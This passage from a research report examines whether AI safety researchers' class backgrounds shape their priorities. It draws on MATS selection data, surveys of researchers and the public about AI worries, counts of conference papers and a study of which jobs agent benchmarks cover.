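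The score matters for the class claim because it measures how people prioritise harms. The analysis does not give the reference order, and applicants who match it may simply know more about the field. But if the order puts loss of control near the top and job loss near the bottom, a former warehouse worker who reversed them would get a low score, however able she was. A filter like this would select researchers with similar priorities, whatever their class. That would fit with Rethink Priorities' *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* (2025), which found that demographics had a limited role in members' priorities and that involvement in the movement was by far the strongest predictor.

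MATS also gives less credit for experience in other fields. MATS (2026) describes how language models grade applicants for technical projects on research skill (R), technical execution (T) and soft skills (S), and combine the grades into a score:

C = 0.50R + 0.35T + 0.15S

Before this, R is multiplied by 1 if the applicant's experience is directly relevant to the projects she wants, by 0.85 if it is adjacent and by 0.6 if it is distant. Suppose two applicants each get 80 for research skill and the same grades for everything else, but one has spent her career in a distant field. Her R falls to 48, which lowers her overall score by 16 points. She would need about 46 more points for technical execution to catch up. The discount is reasonable if relevant experience leads to better research, but it works against people who come to the field late from other kinds of work.

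MATS's *10.0 process & design questions* records 126 offers from 2,203 applications for summer 2026. About 600 applicants reached the final stage, when mentors choose whom they want. Mentors shortlisted 15.2% of people who had applied before and 6.2% of first-time applicants. Repeat applicants may have improved in the meantime, or the weaker ones may have given up. In either case, it helps to be able to afford to apply again.

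Connections seem to matter too. MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* reports that mentors shortlisted 19.6% of applicants with a referee from an AI safety organisation and 7.2% of the rest. The figure was 4.4% for applicants with a referee from an industry other than AI. These figures don't adjust for ability, and people usually get references by doing good work. But MATS also found that references from safety organisations only modestly predicted how mentors later rated the fellows, and that other parts of the application mostly accounted for that relationship.

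Employers rely on references even more. In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leaders and funders, and concluded that the strongest signals in hiring were having worked with the candidate and a strong endorsement from a trusted colleague. Ordinary academic references carried little weight because "every professor says their students are brilliant". The underlying problem is a shortage of senior researchers. Organisations that can't spare anyone to train beginners look for candidates who need little supervision, and rely on trusted colleagues to identify them.

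Fellowships partly make up for a lack of connections by giving newcomers a mentor who can vouch for them. When MATS surveyed its alumni, 32 credited the programme with improving their skills, 24 with providing professional connections and 21 with providing a mentor's reference. The survey was voluntary and probably attracted the more successful alumni.

Fellowships also help with money. MATS pays a stipend of $19,200, or $40 an hour over twelve 40-hour weeks. It also provides free housing and food and covers travel and visa costs. For someone with no savings, this is a much better offer than an unpaid internship. Applicants can be of any nationality and need no experience in AI safety. MATS sometimes reduces the hours for exceptionally strong candidates with other responsibilities.

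The help ends with the fellowship. Many of the jobs are in San Francisco, London or Washington, where rents are high, and a fellow who finishes without an offer has to pay to stay near potential employers or go home and risk being forgotten. The options people have before the fellowship matter too. When MATS asked its summer 2023 fellows what they might have done instead, half said independent research and 41% said a job at a technology company (they could choose more than one answer). Few people from poor families could spend a summer on independent research without a grant.

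### Ethics and policy

AI ethics draws more than AI safety does on disciplines such as sociology and anthropology, but these are not clearly more open than computer science to people from modest backgrounds. In the survey by Morgan and colleagues, 19% of sociologists and 23% of anthropologists had a parent with a PhD, slightly lower shares than in computer science. But about 54% of sociologists and 55% of anthropologists had a parent with any graduate degree, including a master's, compared with 52% of computer scientists and 7% of American adults.

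Leading figures in AI ethics have also come through elite institutions. Timnit Gebru, who founded DAIR, has a doctorate from Stanford and used to work at Google. The communities differ more clearly in what they count as a qualification. DAIR values researchers' lived experience of the harms they study, whereas the MATS formula has no separate term for it.

People who want to work in AI policy face a different obstacle. The employers MATS interviewed wanted candidates with direct experience of government, because much of what matters, such as when to raise an issue and whom to approach, is hard to learn from reading. They recommended placing trainees in congressional offices, think tanks and agencies. MATS conducted fewer interviews about policy than about technical research, so this evidence is weaker. If the finding is right, though, policy may be harder than technical work to enter without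 money or contacts, because people can learn to program at home but can't get government experience that way.

People who enter the field can move between industry, universities and policy organisations. Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre that hosted Ahmed's research, notes that members of the AI safety community have spread through all three, and that this ensures they continue to influence debates about AI. The background of a fairly small group could therefore matter well beyond AI safety.

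### The argument about insularity

People in AI safety disagree about whether relying so much on one another is a problem. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) interviewed experts about the mistakes the field was making, and Transformer reports that being "too insular" was one of the two main complaints.

Defenders of AI safety's insularity mostly argue that it makes work faster. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, the independent researcher Alex Altair says that he can message someone he already knows, but has to vet a stranger. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the nonprofit Apollo Research, says that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which is too slow for research on the most advanced models. Until recently, the people who cared about alignment also had to train and fund one another because most academics considered it "very fringe", according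 to David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal.

Critics reply that researchers who share offices, friends and sometimes partners can mistake agreement for truth. Some academics who study language models complain that newcomers from safety programmes ignore mainstream conferences and so rediscover existing methods. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, thinks the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain what happens inside a model, is "misguided". He blames the surge on the enthusiasm of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. If he's right about the cause, a few well-connected people can redirect much of the field.

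These complaints aren't about class, since a close-knit group from any class could be just as prone to groupthink. But people tend to know others with similar backgrounds, so a field that hires through acquaintances will probably keep whatever class mix it started with. The argument from speed also seems weaker now. Relying on friends made sense when hardly anyone else was interested, but a programme with over 2,000 applicants is likely to overlook good people if it gives much weight to who they know.

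Akshyae Singh, who co-founded a programme for people who make videos about AI safety, told Transformer that people in the field rarely try anything without concrete proof that it will work. Nobody has yet shown that a more diverse field would be more effective. MATS could start to collect some evidence with fairly little effort. It already records applicants' gender and education, their ranking of AI risks and how mentors rate them as fellows. If it also asked what the main earner in their household did when they were 14, it could check whether class origin predicts any of the rest.

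## Whether worries about AI differ by background

No one seems to have surveyed AI researchers about both their worries about AI and their parents' occupations. Several teams have asked about the worries, though, and compared the answers of men and women, of company and university staff, or of researchers and the public. If background has much influence on people's worries about AI, some of these comparisons should show it.

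### What AI researchers say worries them most

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, ran what they think is the largest survey of AI researchers so far. The team, at University College London, emailed 99,516 people chosen at random from a list of about 165,000 who had posted AI papers online between January 2020 and February 2024. The survey was open for a month in June and July 2024, and the team analysed 4,260 replies.

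Of the survey's respondents, 71% had a doctorate and another 22% had some other graduate degree. Men made up 81% of respondents, and 77% of respondents worked at universities or research organisations. About 17% worked in low- and middle-income countries, mostly China and India. The survey was only in English.

Earlier surveys had mostly asked researchers for predictions, such as the probability that AI will cause human extinction. O'Donovan's team thought this hid how varied researchers' opinions were, so they asked an open question: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" They sorted the 3,718 answers by hand into 51 categories, putting some answers in two or three.

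No single worry dominated the answers. Malicious use, meaning deliberate harm by criminals or others, was the most common, at 10.6%, followed by incorrect or inappropriate use (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). Bias appeared in 4.5% of answers, inequality in 3.8% and existential risk in 3.4%.

O'Donovan and colleagues present the figure for existential risk (3.4%) as a corrective to the attention it gets in AI safety. But the figure depends on how they divided the categories. They separately counted alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified fears about safety (1.6%) and human disempowerment (1.0%). Together with existential risk, these come to 12%, which would top the list. That total is too high, because some answers fall into more than one category and some respondents probably weren't thinking of a catastrophe. It would also be fair to combine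 the various kinds of bad use, which appear in nearly 25% of answers. Worries about how people use AI are therefore much more common either way, but worries about advanced AI are less marginal than 3.4% suggests.

The survey is also more than two years old, and a new one might well find more concern about existential risk. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in September that many people who build AI, or use it obsessively, worry that it could severely damage or destroy humanity.

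Even so, the survey answers count against a simple version of the class claim, in which a privileged position is enough to make extinction someone's main worry. The respondents were mostly male professionals with advanced degrees, and they named misuse, misinformation and jobs far more often than extinction. However, most of them develop or apply AI and few specialise in its harms, so the survey is weak evidence about the priorities of AI safety researchers in particular.

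Some respondents who named jobs as a worry may have been thinking of their own class. One feared mass unemployment because "this is the first time that AI may replace white collar jobs entirely". The self-interest explanation would predict this answer, but it is only one, and the team did not count how many of the other answers about jobs concerned office work.

### Differences by gender, employer and belief

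The table shows the main differences the team reported between groups of researchers. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can match people across most tasks, but the team let respondents interpret the term themselves.

| Worry | Share of one group | Share of the other |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | Women: 8% | Men: 4% |
| Jobs | Company staff: 9% | University staff: 7% |
| Hype | Company staff: 7% | University staff: 4% |
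| Environment | Company staff: 0% | University staff: 2% |
| Existential risk or alignment | People who think AGI is inevitable: 5% | People who don't: 1% |
| Hype | People who think AGI is inevitable: 2% | People who don't: 10% |

To judge whether such differences could be due to chance, O’Donovan and colleagues used a two-sample test of proportions. If shares p₁ and p₂ of two groups with n₁ and n₂ members name a worry, and p is the share in both groups together, the test calculates:

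z = (p₁ − p₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

The top of the fraction is the difference between the groups, and the bottom is the typical size of the difference that chance alone would produce. If the groups really were the same, z would be above 1.96 or below −1.96 only about one time in twenty.

If women and men answered the open question at the same rate, roughly 670 women and 3,010 men answered it. Bias was named by 8% of the women and 4% of the men, a difference that is very unlikely to be due to chance (z is about 4.4). The difference between company and university staff in naming jobs is borderline, with z about 1.95 at most, and the published percentages are rounded. The team tested only selected comparisons, but 51 categories and five ways of dividing the respondents allow 255, and about 13 would appear significant by chance even if no groups differed. The gender difference on bias is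 large enough to remain convincing given that many possible comparisons, but the difference on jobs is not.

The test cannot show why two groups differ. Women may name bias more often because more of them have experienced it, as the limited-experience explanation would predict. Or they may be more likely to work in parts of AI research where bias is a standard topic. To tell these explanations apart, the team would have to compare men and women who work on the same subjects.

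A real difference between groups can also have little effect on the field's overall priorities. Women were twice as likely as men to name bias, but 92% of women named something else. If half of AI researchers were women, and they answered as the current ones do, the share of the field naming bias would rise from just under 5% to 6%. That increase of about a quarter is somewhat larger than the effects estimated earlier for class origin, but researchers would still name bias much less often than misinformation.

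The result for the environment fits the employer-interest explanation, since AI's environmental harms are embarrassing for companies that sell it. If company staff had named the environment as often as everyone else, about ten would have done so, but almost none did. However, the team put electricity and water use in a separate category and did not report a similar gap there. Company staff were also slightly more likely than others to name jobs, although job losses are at least as embarrassing for an AI company as carbon emissions. Many of the company staff probably work for companies that don't sell AI.

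Beliefs about the technology made more difference than gender or employer. Researchers who thought AGI was inevitable were about five times as likely as the others to name existential risk or alignment. Rethink Priorities similarly found that involvement in effective altruism predicts members' priorities much better than demographics do. Class might still have an indirect effect by influencing who comes to believe AGI is inevitable.

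### What the low response rate does to the result

The team reports a response rate of 7.6%, which is the share of invited researchers who started the survey. Only 5,318 finished it, and the team analysed answers from 4,260, about 4.3% of those invited.

A survey with a 4% response rate is as reliable as any other of the same size if the people who reply hold the same opinions as those who don't. But interest in the subject probably affects both people's opinions and whether they reply. If researchers whose main worry is existential risk were half as likely as others to reply, perhaps because they found a general survey about AI and society beside the point, their true share would be about 6.6%, not the survey's 3.4%. If they were twice as likely to reply, it would be about 1.7%. Existential risk would remain behind misuse and misinformation in both cases, so the general picture is fairly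 robust, but the exact figure isn't.

Comparisons between groups may be more reliable than the percentages themselves. If worrying about bias makes men and women equally keen to reply, both percentages will be too high, but women will still be about twice as likely as men to name it. The comparison is misleading only if the effect differs by gender. The z-test doesn't correct for such a difference, because it assumes that respondents are a random sample, and a larger sample with the same slant would only make a wrong answer look more certain.

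### What men and women want to study

People don't always research what worries them, but the topics they want to work on can differ by gender. MATS compared the research interests of 719 people who applied to its summer 2024 and winter 2024–25 programmes and gave their gender. Interest leaned most towards men in mechanistic interpretability and most towards women in AI governance, the study of rules and institutions for AI. Women were also more likely to choose cooperative AI, which concerns how AI systems can work with one another and with people.

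MATS suggests that academic background may explain why men and women differ in their research interests. Men make up about 80% of people in software engineering and physics, which lead naturally to interpretability, while women make up about 60% of people in the humanities, which lead more naturally to governance. If background is the cause, a man with a history degree should have much the same interests as a woman with one.

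These preferences are also mostly about methods. One person can study governance and another can study how models work inside, both to prevent the same catastrophe. Recruiting more women might therefore change how AI safety researchers tackle catastrophic risk without leading them to focus more on issues such as automated welfare decisions.

### Experts and the public

AI researchers and the public differ mainly about AI's benefits, and the gap between them is much wider than most of the gaps among researchers. O'Donovan and colleagues compared the researchers they surveyed with members of the British public who answered the same questions for the Office for National Statistics in 2023. When asked to choose AI's negative effects from a list, the two groups picked the same top three: disinformation, use of personal data without consent, and cybercrime. The public's fourth choice was worse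 customer service, and the researchers' was less social interaction. But 36% of the public thought AI could not have a positive impact on people's lives, compared with under 1% of researchers.

The researchers came from 92 countries and the members of the public came from only one, although researchers based in Britain gave broadly similar answers to the rest. A fixed list also makes agreement more likely, since nobody can choose a harm that the survey's designers left out. If low-paid workers have a distinctive worry that officials writing a questionnaire didn't think of, it wouldn't show up in this comparison.

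Luye Bao and colleagues (2025), whose survey of 2,352 AI scientists O'Donovan and colleagues summarise, found something similar by another method, which sorts people statistically into types according to how they perceive risks and benefits. The most common type among scientists was the ambivalent, who saw high risks and high benefits. They made up 40.9% of scientists and 21.2% of the public. Only 9.5% of scientists were sceptical, compared with 25.3% of the public. AI scientists therefore seem to be aware of the risks. About 8% of the scientists they contacted replied, so non-response is a problem here too. The team looked for links with political ideology, deference to scientific authority and news consumption, none of which measures class.

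*How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports two surveys about specific harms by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. Pew surveyed 5,410 US adults in August 2024 and 1,013 AI experts over the following months. The experts had written papers or given talks for at least one of 21 AI conferences, including some on ethics and policy. The table shows the share of each group that was extremely or very concerned about each harm.

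| Harm | AI experts | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| People getting inaccurate information | 70% | 66% |
| Bias in decisions made by AI | 55% | 55% |
| Less connection between people | 37% | 57% |
| Job loss | 25% | 56% |

These experts were just as concerned about bias as the public, although critics often say that AI research neglects bias because the people it harms are unlike the researchers. The experts were much less concerned than the public about job loss.

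The experts did expect AI to reduce manual and service jobs. Of the experts, 62% expected fewer jobs for truck drivers over the next 20 years, compared with 33% of the public, and about three-quarters of both groups expected fewer jobs for cashiers. Limited experience of such work therefore probably doesn't explain why only 39% of the experts expected fewer jobs overall, compared with 64% of the public. They may have been less worried because they thought new jobs would replace the old ones, or because they expected AI to benefit them personally, as 76% of them did, compared with 24% of the public. The second reason fits the self-interest explanation better, but McClain and colleagues did not test which one mattered.

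Experts' views also differed by gender, with 63% of men and 36% of women thinking AI would have a positive impact on the United States. The gap in percentage points was smaller among the public, at 22% of men and 12% of women, but in both groups men were a little under twice as likely as women to be positive.

Gender explains little of the gap between experts and the public. Among experts, 56% expected AI to have a positive impact, compared with 17% of the public. The experts' figures imply that about three-quarters of them were men. If half had been women with the same views as the women who replied, about 50% of experts would have expected a positive impact, still almost three times the public's figure.

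Experts' views also differed by employer. Among university experts, 60% had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies. Working for a company may make people trust companies more, or people who distrust companies may stay in universities. Because there are no reliable figures on the makeup of AI experts as a whole, Pew did not weight the experts' answers, and the results describe only those who replied.

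### Education, occupation and the fear of job loss

Critics are particularly interested in the poorer members of the public. Anthropic (2026), which makes the Claude models, published a survey of 51,993 Americans from November and December 2025. Respondents rated how worried they were about each of 20 possible harms. Job loss came first, with 64% at least somewhat worried, ahead of people becoming unable to think for themselves (56%) and misinformation (52%). Job loss was also the most common worry in every state and among supporters of both main parties.

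People with different levels of education gave similar answers to most questions, but those with postgraduate degrees were nearly 10 percentage points more likely to worry about job loss than those with no more than a high-school education. The usual picture of anxious manual workers and secure professionals would suggest the opposite.

Anthropic suggests that educated people worry more because their work overlaps more with what people already ask AI to do. Its *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026) supports this with a separate survey of Claude users, in which people in occupations more exposed to AI expressed more concern about displacement. So did people early in their careers and those who said AI had sped up their work the most. Claude users are not typical workers, but the pattern is plausible.

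In the survey of the general public, however, people who used AI at work every day were less likely to worry about job loss (54%) than those who never used it (70%). Regular use may show people what AI can't do, or people who are relaxed about AI may be more willing to use it. The heaviest users were disproportionately college-educated but less worried than average about every harm on the list, so education seems to go with more worry and use with less.

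The link with education could be explained equally well by self-interest or by the order in which AI becomes able to do different jobs. A survey could test this by asking warehouse workers and accountants how much they worry about their own jobs and each other's. If self-interest is the explanation, each group would worry mainly about its own jobs, but if the order of capability is, both would worry more about the accountants' jobs.

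The same figures make it harder to attribute AI experts' lower concern about job loss to their education. Among the public, more educated people worry more, yet AI experts, who are among the most educated people in the country, worried much less than the public in Pew's survey. Something about working in AI, such as being enthusiastic about the technology or expecting to profit from it, probably matters more. The comparison is rough because Pew surveyed the experts in 2024 and counted only strong concern, while Anthropic surveyed the public more than a year later and also counted mild worry.

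Opinions about jobs can also change faster than people's class backgrounds. Cross (2026) reports in *Young Adults' AI Job Anxiety Peaks, June 2026 Pew Survey* that 73% of Americans under 30 now expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next two decades, up from 61% in 2024. This brought them roughly level with people aged 30 to 64. Young adults' class backgrounds would have changed little in two years, so something else must explain the rise, such as better AI, a harder search for work or more news about both.

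### What people at an AI company expect

People who work at AI companies now expect a great deal of disruption, including to their own jobs. In August 2026 Anthropic asked its staff and US adults mostly the same questions. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) report in *The AI expectations gap* that 91% of staff and 39% of US adults expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Over half of staff thought AI would be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of American workers.

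These are expectations about what AI will be able to do, and someone can expect AI to take over most of her work and still look forward to it, particularly if she owns shares in the company that makes it. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. The staff seem to differ from the public much more in how capable they expect AI to become than in what they think capable AI would do to jobs.

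The survey is better evidence about closeness to the technology than about class. *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the study, gives the sample as 1,334 staff and 10,980 US adults. The staff came from every department of one company and had access to its models and a stake in its success. They could skip a question but could not answer "don't know". Between 12% and 21% of the public chose that answer, depending on the question, and the researchers excluded those responses. The public's views also changed quickly. When pollsters asked again in September about a Nobel-level discovery, 44% said yes.

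### Which differences are large

The widest gaps are between people who work on AI and people who don't. They exceed 30 percentage points on concern about job loss, on AI's overall impact and on what AI will be able to do by 2030. The gap between male and female experts on AI's overall impact is nearly as wide. Worry about job loss differs by about 10 points with education, but most other answers differ much less. In the London survey, men and women differed by only four points on bias, and people with different employers differed by only two on jobs, though respondents could name only one worry, which makes gaps look smaller.

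None of these surveys measures the effect of class origin, because none compares people whose parents did different jobs. Gender is a poor substitute, judging by Morgan and colleagues' figures on professors' parents. Employer is a closer measure if class means financial dependence, but a university researcher can depend on a company grant, and a company researcher with rare skills can easily find another job.

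Current income would be easier to study than class background. Anthropic's results for 51,993 Americans compare people by education, party and use of AI, but not by income. The polling for Sacher and colleagues recorded household income because the researchers used it to make their sample match the population, so they could check whether richer and poorer Americans expect different things from AI.

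## What research papers and benchmarks cover

To publish on a harm that worries them, researchers need a method, data and a conference that will accept the paper. Several teams have counted papers and benchmarks to see which harms get studied. Their results depend heavily on how they sorted the papers.

### Safety papers at three conferences

A 2026 count covers all 55,794 papers that the three leading machine-learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) have accepted since 2019. A language model classified each paper by its title and abstract into one of four groups: safety, ethics and fairness, truthfulness and reliability, or general capabilities. Safety papers rose from 9 in 2019 (0.3% of that year's papers) to 999 in 2026 (8.3%), although the 2026 figures don't include NeurIPS. The model then sorted the 2,328 safety papers into 17 topics.

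| Topic | What the papers study | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | What happens inside a model | 657 |
| Alignment training | How to train a model to behave as intended | 457 |
| Red-teaming | How to provoke a model into misbehaving | 286 |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | Whether a model could help cause serious harm | 55 |
| Policy and governance | Rules and institutions for AI | 26 |
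| Control | How to limit the damage a misaligned model could do | 9 |
| Biological risk | Whether AI could help someone make a biological weapon | 3 |

None of the 17 topics is labour. A paper on how AI affects warehouse workers would have to go under policy and governance or fall outside the safety group. The count therefore doesn't measure how much safety researchers neglect job loss, because the sorting scheme more or less excludes job loss from safety.

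*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) has a group of keywords for labour and well-being, including job automation, economic displacement and worker surveillance. In a test, the ethics keywords picked up 80% of known ethics papers but also 56% of unrelated ones, so the researchers added a second filter.

*Brainrot* (2026) uses a broader definition of safety and finds that about 12% of papers at leading AI conferences in 2025 were about it, compared with 6.1% in the count of three conferences, though the two cover slightly different conferences. The definition also changes which topics rank highest. In *Brainrot*, the main safety topics are information hazards, such as models leaking private data, and discrimination and hate speech, whereas the other count puts most work on discrimination under ethics. Whether safety researchers appear to neglect discrimination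 or favour it therefore depends on which count is used.

The same problem affects Silva's finding that only 8 of 450 papers mentioning race were safety papers, and that none of the 8 made race central. Papers about racial bias usually count as ethics, so we should expect few in the safety group. Silva's comparison of conferences is more informative because it doesn't depend on how papers are divided between safety and ethics. Four large conferences (ICLR, ICML, NeurIPS and AAAI) published a combined 30 papers that focused on race, while FAccT, a much smaller conference on fairness, accountability and transparency, published 79.

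A shortage of conference papers on a harm is weak evidence that safety researchers don't care about it. Machine-learning conferences favour new methods and experiments, and much safety research appears instead in reports, preprints and blog posts. The conferences have accepted only three safety papers mainly about biological weapons, which could kill researchers as easily as anyone else, so the lack of a labour topic doesn't show that researchers only care about harms that could reach them.

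Most of the recent growth has come from outside the close-knit community that recruits through programmes such as MATS. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a link to a known safety organisation or funder, compared with 150 of the 954 papers with available text in 2026. These figures miss some links, but the community's hiring habits can't directly explain what most of these researchers study. Those habits might still have an indirect influence if newcomers take up topics that the community made popular.

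### Research on AI after its release

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, asked how much research deals with AI products already in use. They collected 9,439 generative AI papers, dated January 2020 to March 2025, from researchers at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. They classified 1,178 of the papers as safety and reliability research. They also searched titles and abstracts for words associated with high-stakes uses and problems, including medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion and copyright. 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers contained any of these words.

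These percentages make the neglect look worse than it is, because they are shares of all papers on generative AI, including those that try to make models more capable. The team's figures imply that roughly one in six safety papers dealt with these subjects. The search may also have missed relevant papers. Strauss and colleagues list "hospital", "health insurance" and "clinician" as their medical keywords, so it could have missed a paper that mentioned only patients. Their list of high-stakes subjects has no category for labour, although it includes hiring under commercial uses.

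Comparing companies with universities helps test the employer-interest explanation. After dividing the credit for joint papers, Strauss and colleagues attribute 1,527 papers to the companies and 3,578 to the universities. Relative to their total output, companies published about a third as much as universities on misinformation, but twice as much on accuracy, which includes false statements by chatbots and errors in code. Inaccurate answers drive away paying customers, whereas misinformation often harms people who have never used the product. We would expect this pattern if companies favoured research that helped them sell AI.

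The numbers are small, though, with only 8 company papers on misinformation and 24 on accuracy. Companies may also study errors more because they can see how customers use their products, while university researchers mostly have to rely on news reports and a few collections of released conversations. This limited data would help explain why universities, which have less to lose from embarrassing findings, still published little on most of these subjects.

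Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives and a philosophy of existential risk that treats the model itself as the source of danger, which draws attention away from how people use it. People of any class could hold that philosophy. Whatever the reasons for them, companies' choices have a disproportionate influence on other researchers. Company papers received an average of 78 citations each, compared with 22 for university papers.

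### Labour in ethics and safety papers

If safety researchers leave labour to AI ethics, there should be many ethics papers about it. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh provide the most detailed figures. Their 1,770 ethics papers are the complete proceedings of FAccT and AIES, a conference on AI, ethics and society, from 2018 to July 2025. Safety has no equivalent conference, so they took 1,780 safety papers from an earlier review and from the websites of selected laboratories and researchers. One of the two labelled the papers in random order, giving each up to three risks from a list of 60 for ethics papers and 56 for safety papers.

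The ethics list has four labels about work: software that manages or monitors workers (22 papers), the treatment of people who label data for AI companies (16), job displacement and wages (15), and loss of skills (9). Together, these labels cover at most 3.5% of ethics papers, while bias in automated decisions is the subject of nearly half (843 papers). The safety list has no labels about work.

The gap between bias and labour partly reflects the choice of a conference with "fairness" in its name. Many papers on bias also concern decisions about hiring, loans or welfare benefits, which matter a great deal to poor people. But the gap still weakens the argument that labour gets little attention because safety researchers are unusually privileged or preoccupied with extinction, since the research community most critical of AI safety doesn't publish much about labour either.

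The ease of studying bias explains the attention it gets better than self-interest does. Most AI researchers are men, and researchers disproportionately belong to the groups that biased systems are least likely to harm. A researcher can download a public dataset, compare how often a program wrongly rejects Black and white applicants, and propose a way to narrow the gap. To study job displacement, she would need employment records covering several years and a way to separate the effects of AI from those of a recession.

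Economists are better placed than computer scientists to study how AI affects work. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (2026) describes the literature on AI and labour economics as having "grown rapidly". Computer scientists could reasonably leave the subject to economists, and conference papers would then greatly understate how much research there is on it. But the same paper notes that economists mainly study output and employment, and seldom ask how losing a job to AI affects someone's well-being. Some of what displaced workers might want to know may therefore still be undone science.

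Ethics and safety researchers have more in common on other subjects, including malicious use, systems that fail when conditions change, and how to teach AI systems human values. But they often study the same problem for different reasons. Ethics researchers want explanations of an AI system's decision so that the people affected can challenge it, whereas safety researchers more often want to catch a failure before it happens.

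Ethics and safety papers also differ in method. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh labelled 290 ethics papers as involving affected communities in the design of fairer systems, an approach they found almost absent from safety papers. If researchers overlook some harms because they have never experienced them, an obvious remedy is to ask people who have, which doesn't require changing the class makeup of the field. But this approach has not led to many papers on labour. The communities may have had other priorities, or researchers may have consulted them only after choosing the topic.

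### Whether publication follows severity

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) provides the best available ratings of how serious different AI risks are. The study, led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), used the Delphi method, in which experts answer questions anonymously, read one another's reasons and revise their answers. Between September and November 2025, 272 experts took part in up to three rounds.

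For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). Catastrophic harm meant, for example, over a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses. If pₖ is the probability that an expert gives to level k, the expected severity is:

S = 1p₁ + 2p₂ + 3p₃ + 4p₄ + 5p₅

An expert who assigned the five severity levels probabilities of 10%, 20%, 30%, 25% and 15% would have an expected severity of 3.15. The panel rated dangerous capabilities, competition between developers, and weapons and cyberattacks highest, each with an average of 3.49. Concentration of power (3.47) and false information (3.44) were so close behind that the order means little.

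The experts also considered what would happen if governments and organisations took pragmatic, cost-effective measures. They still gave five risks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, including inequality and unemployment at 11%. They gave AI systems pursuing goals that conflict with human goals a 9% chance.

The table compares some of these ratings with the number of papers in the closest categories used by Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh. The categories match only roughly, and most of the paper counts are upper limits because one paper can have several labels.

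| Risk | Chance of catastrophe despite pragmatic measures | Experts who rated it | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 12% | 84 | Up to 68 |
| Environmental harm | 12% | 34 | Up to 35 |
| Inequality and unemployment | 11% | 66 | Up to 62 |
| Discrimination | 5–10% | 100 | At least 843 |

The number of papers on each harm clearly doesn't track its rated severity, but the mismatch isn't the one the class claim predicts. Weapons and cyberattacks threaten professionals as well as poor people, yet they had about as many papers as inequality and unemployment. Discrimination had more than ten times as many papers as either pair, despite a lower chance of catastrophe.

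There are good reasons why publication might not follow severity. Cause prioritisation also considers neglect and tractability, which Saeri and colleagues did not ask about. Some severe risks are also poor subjects for computer scientists. Competition between AI developers, for example, may be very dangerous, but political scientists probably have more to say about it. Papers on interpretability, the most common safety topic at the three conferences, could help with several harms rather than one in particular if they succeed.

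The ratings put very different harms at the same level. American employers pay over $10 trillion a year in wages, so a 1% fall would exceed the $100 billion threshold for a catastrophe and count as level 5. A million deaths from a biological weapon would be much worse but would also count as level 5. The ratings may also be biased, because the experts rated only subjects they knew about, and people who specialise in a risk may be especially worried about it.

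The panel in MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* included people whose priorities this report examines, among them professors at Harvard and Oxford, government policymakers, and risk specialists from large companies. About 68% of the panel were men, and 79% of those whose region was known were from North America or Europe. Only two were from Africa. Poorer people might have rated the risks quite differently.

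The panel's highly educated professionals put inequality and unemployment among the five risks most likely to remain catastrophic, so privilege evidently doesn't stop experts from recognising economic harm. If they publish little about it, the obstacle probably arises after they recognise the harm and before they complete a study of it. Limited expertise may be part of that obstacle, since 163 panel members said they knew about the lack of transparency in AI systems and only 66 said they knew about inequality and job quality.

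The panel also rated information, finance and national security as the most vulnerable sectors, and agriculture, manufacturing, and hotels and restaurants as less vulnerable. Saeri and colleagues note that the lower-rated sectors use less AI. The ratings could therefore reflect the order in which AI becomes useful in different industries just as well as they could reflect professionals' worry about professional work.

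### Which jobs the benchmarks test

Benchmarks provide a better test of the class claim, because researchers can compare the work that benchmarks cover with official statistics on people's jobs. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) examined 43 benchmarks for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in several steps, such as fixing a bug or booking a flight. Many of the 72,342 tasks in these benchmarks were nearly identical, so the team sampled 10,288 and used a language model to match each one to kinds of work in O*NET, the US government's database of occupations. The model and human reviewers agreed about 90% of the time in a check of 90 matches.

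The tasks were overwhelmingly in computing and mathematics, which employ 7.6% of American workers. Fields that employ far more people, or pay about as well, had hardly any tasks. The team also estimated how much of the work in each field could be done on a computer.

| Field | Share of work that is digital | Share of benchmark tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% |
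| Law | 70% | 0.3% |

Low-paid work in personal care and service, such as childcare and hairdressing, also got little attention. We should be more cautious about that result because only two of the 43 benchmarks involve physical work. This is partly because many robot tests specify the goal with a picture, which the team couldn't match to an occupation. Robots also can't yet do much of this work, so there is less reason to test them on it. Neither explanation applies to management and law, where most of the work is digital.

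Wang and colleagues studied how well benchmarks represent work, not whether researchers neglect harm. Developers use benchmarks to make AI better at the tasks in them, so a field without benchmarks may be automated more slowly, which could be good for its workers. But nobody will have much warning if AI does become able to replace those workers.

### What explains the concentration on programming

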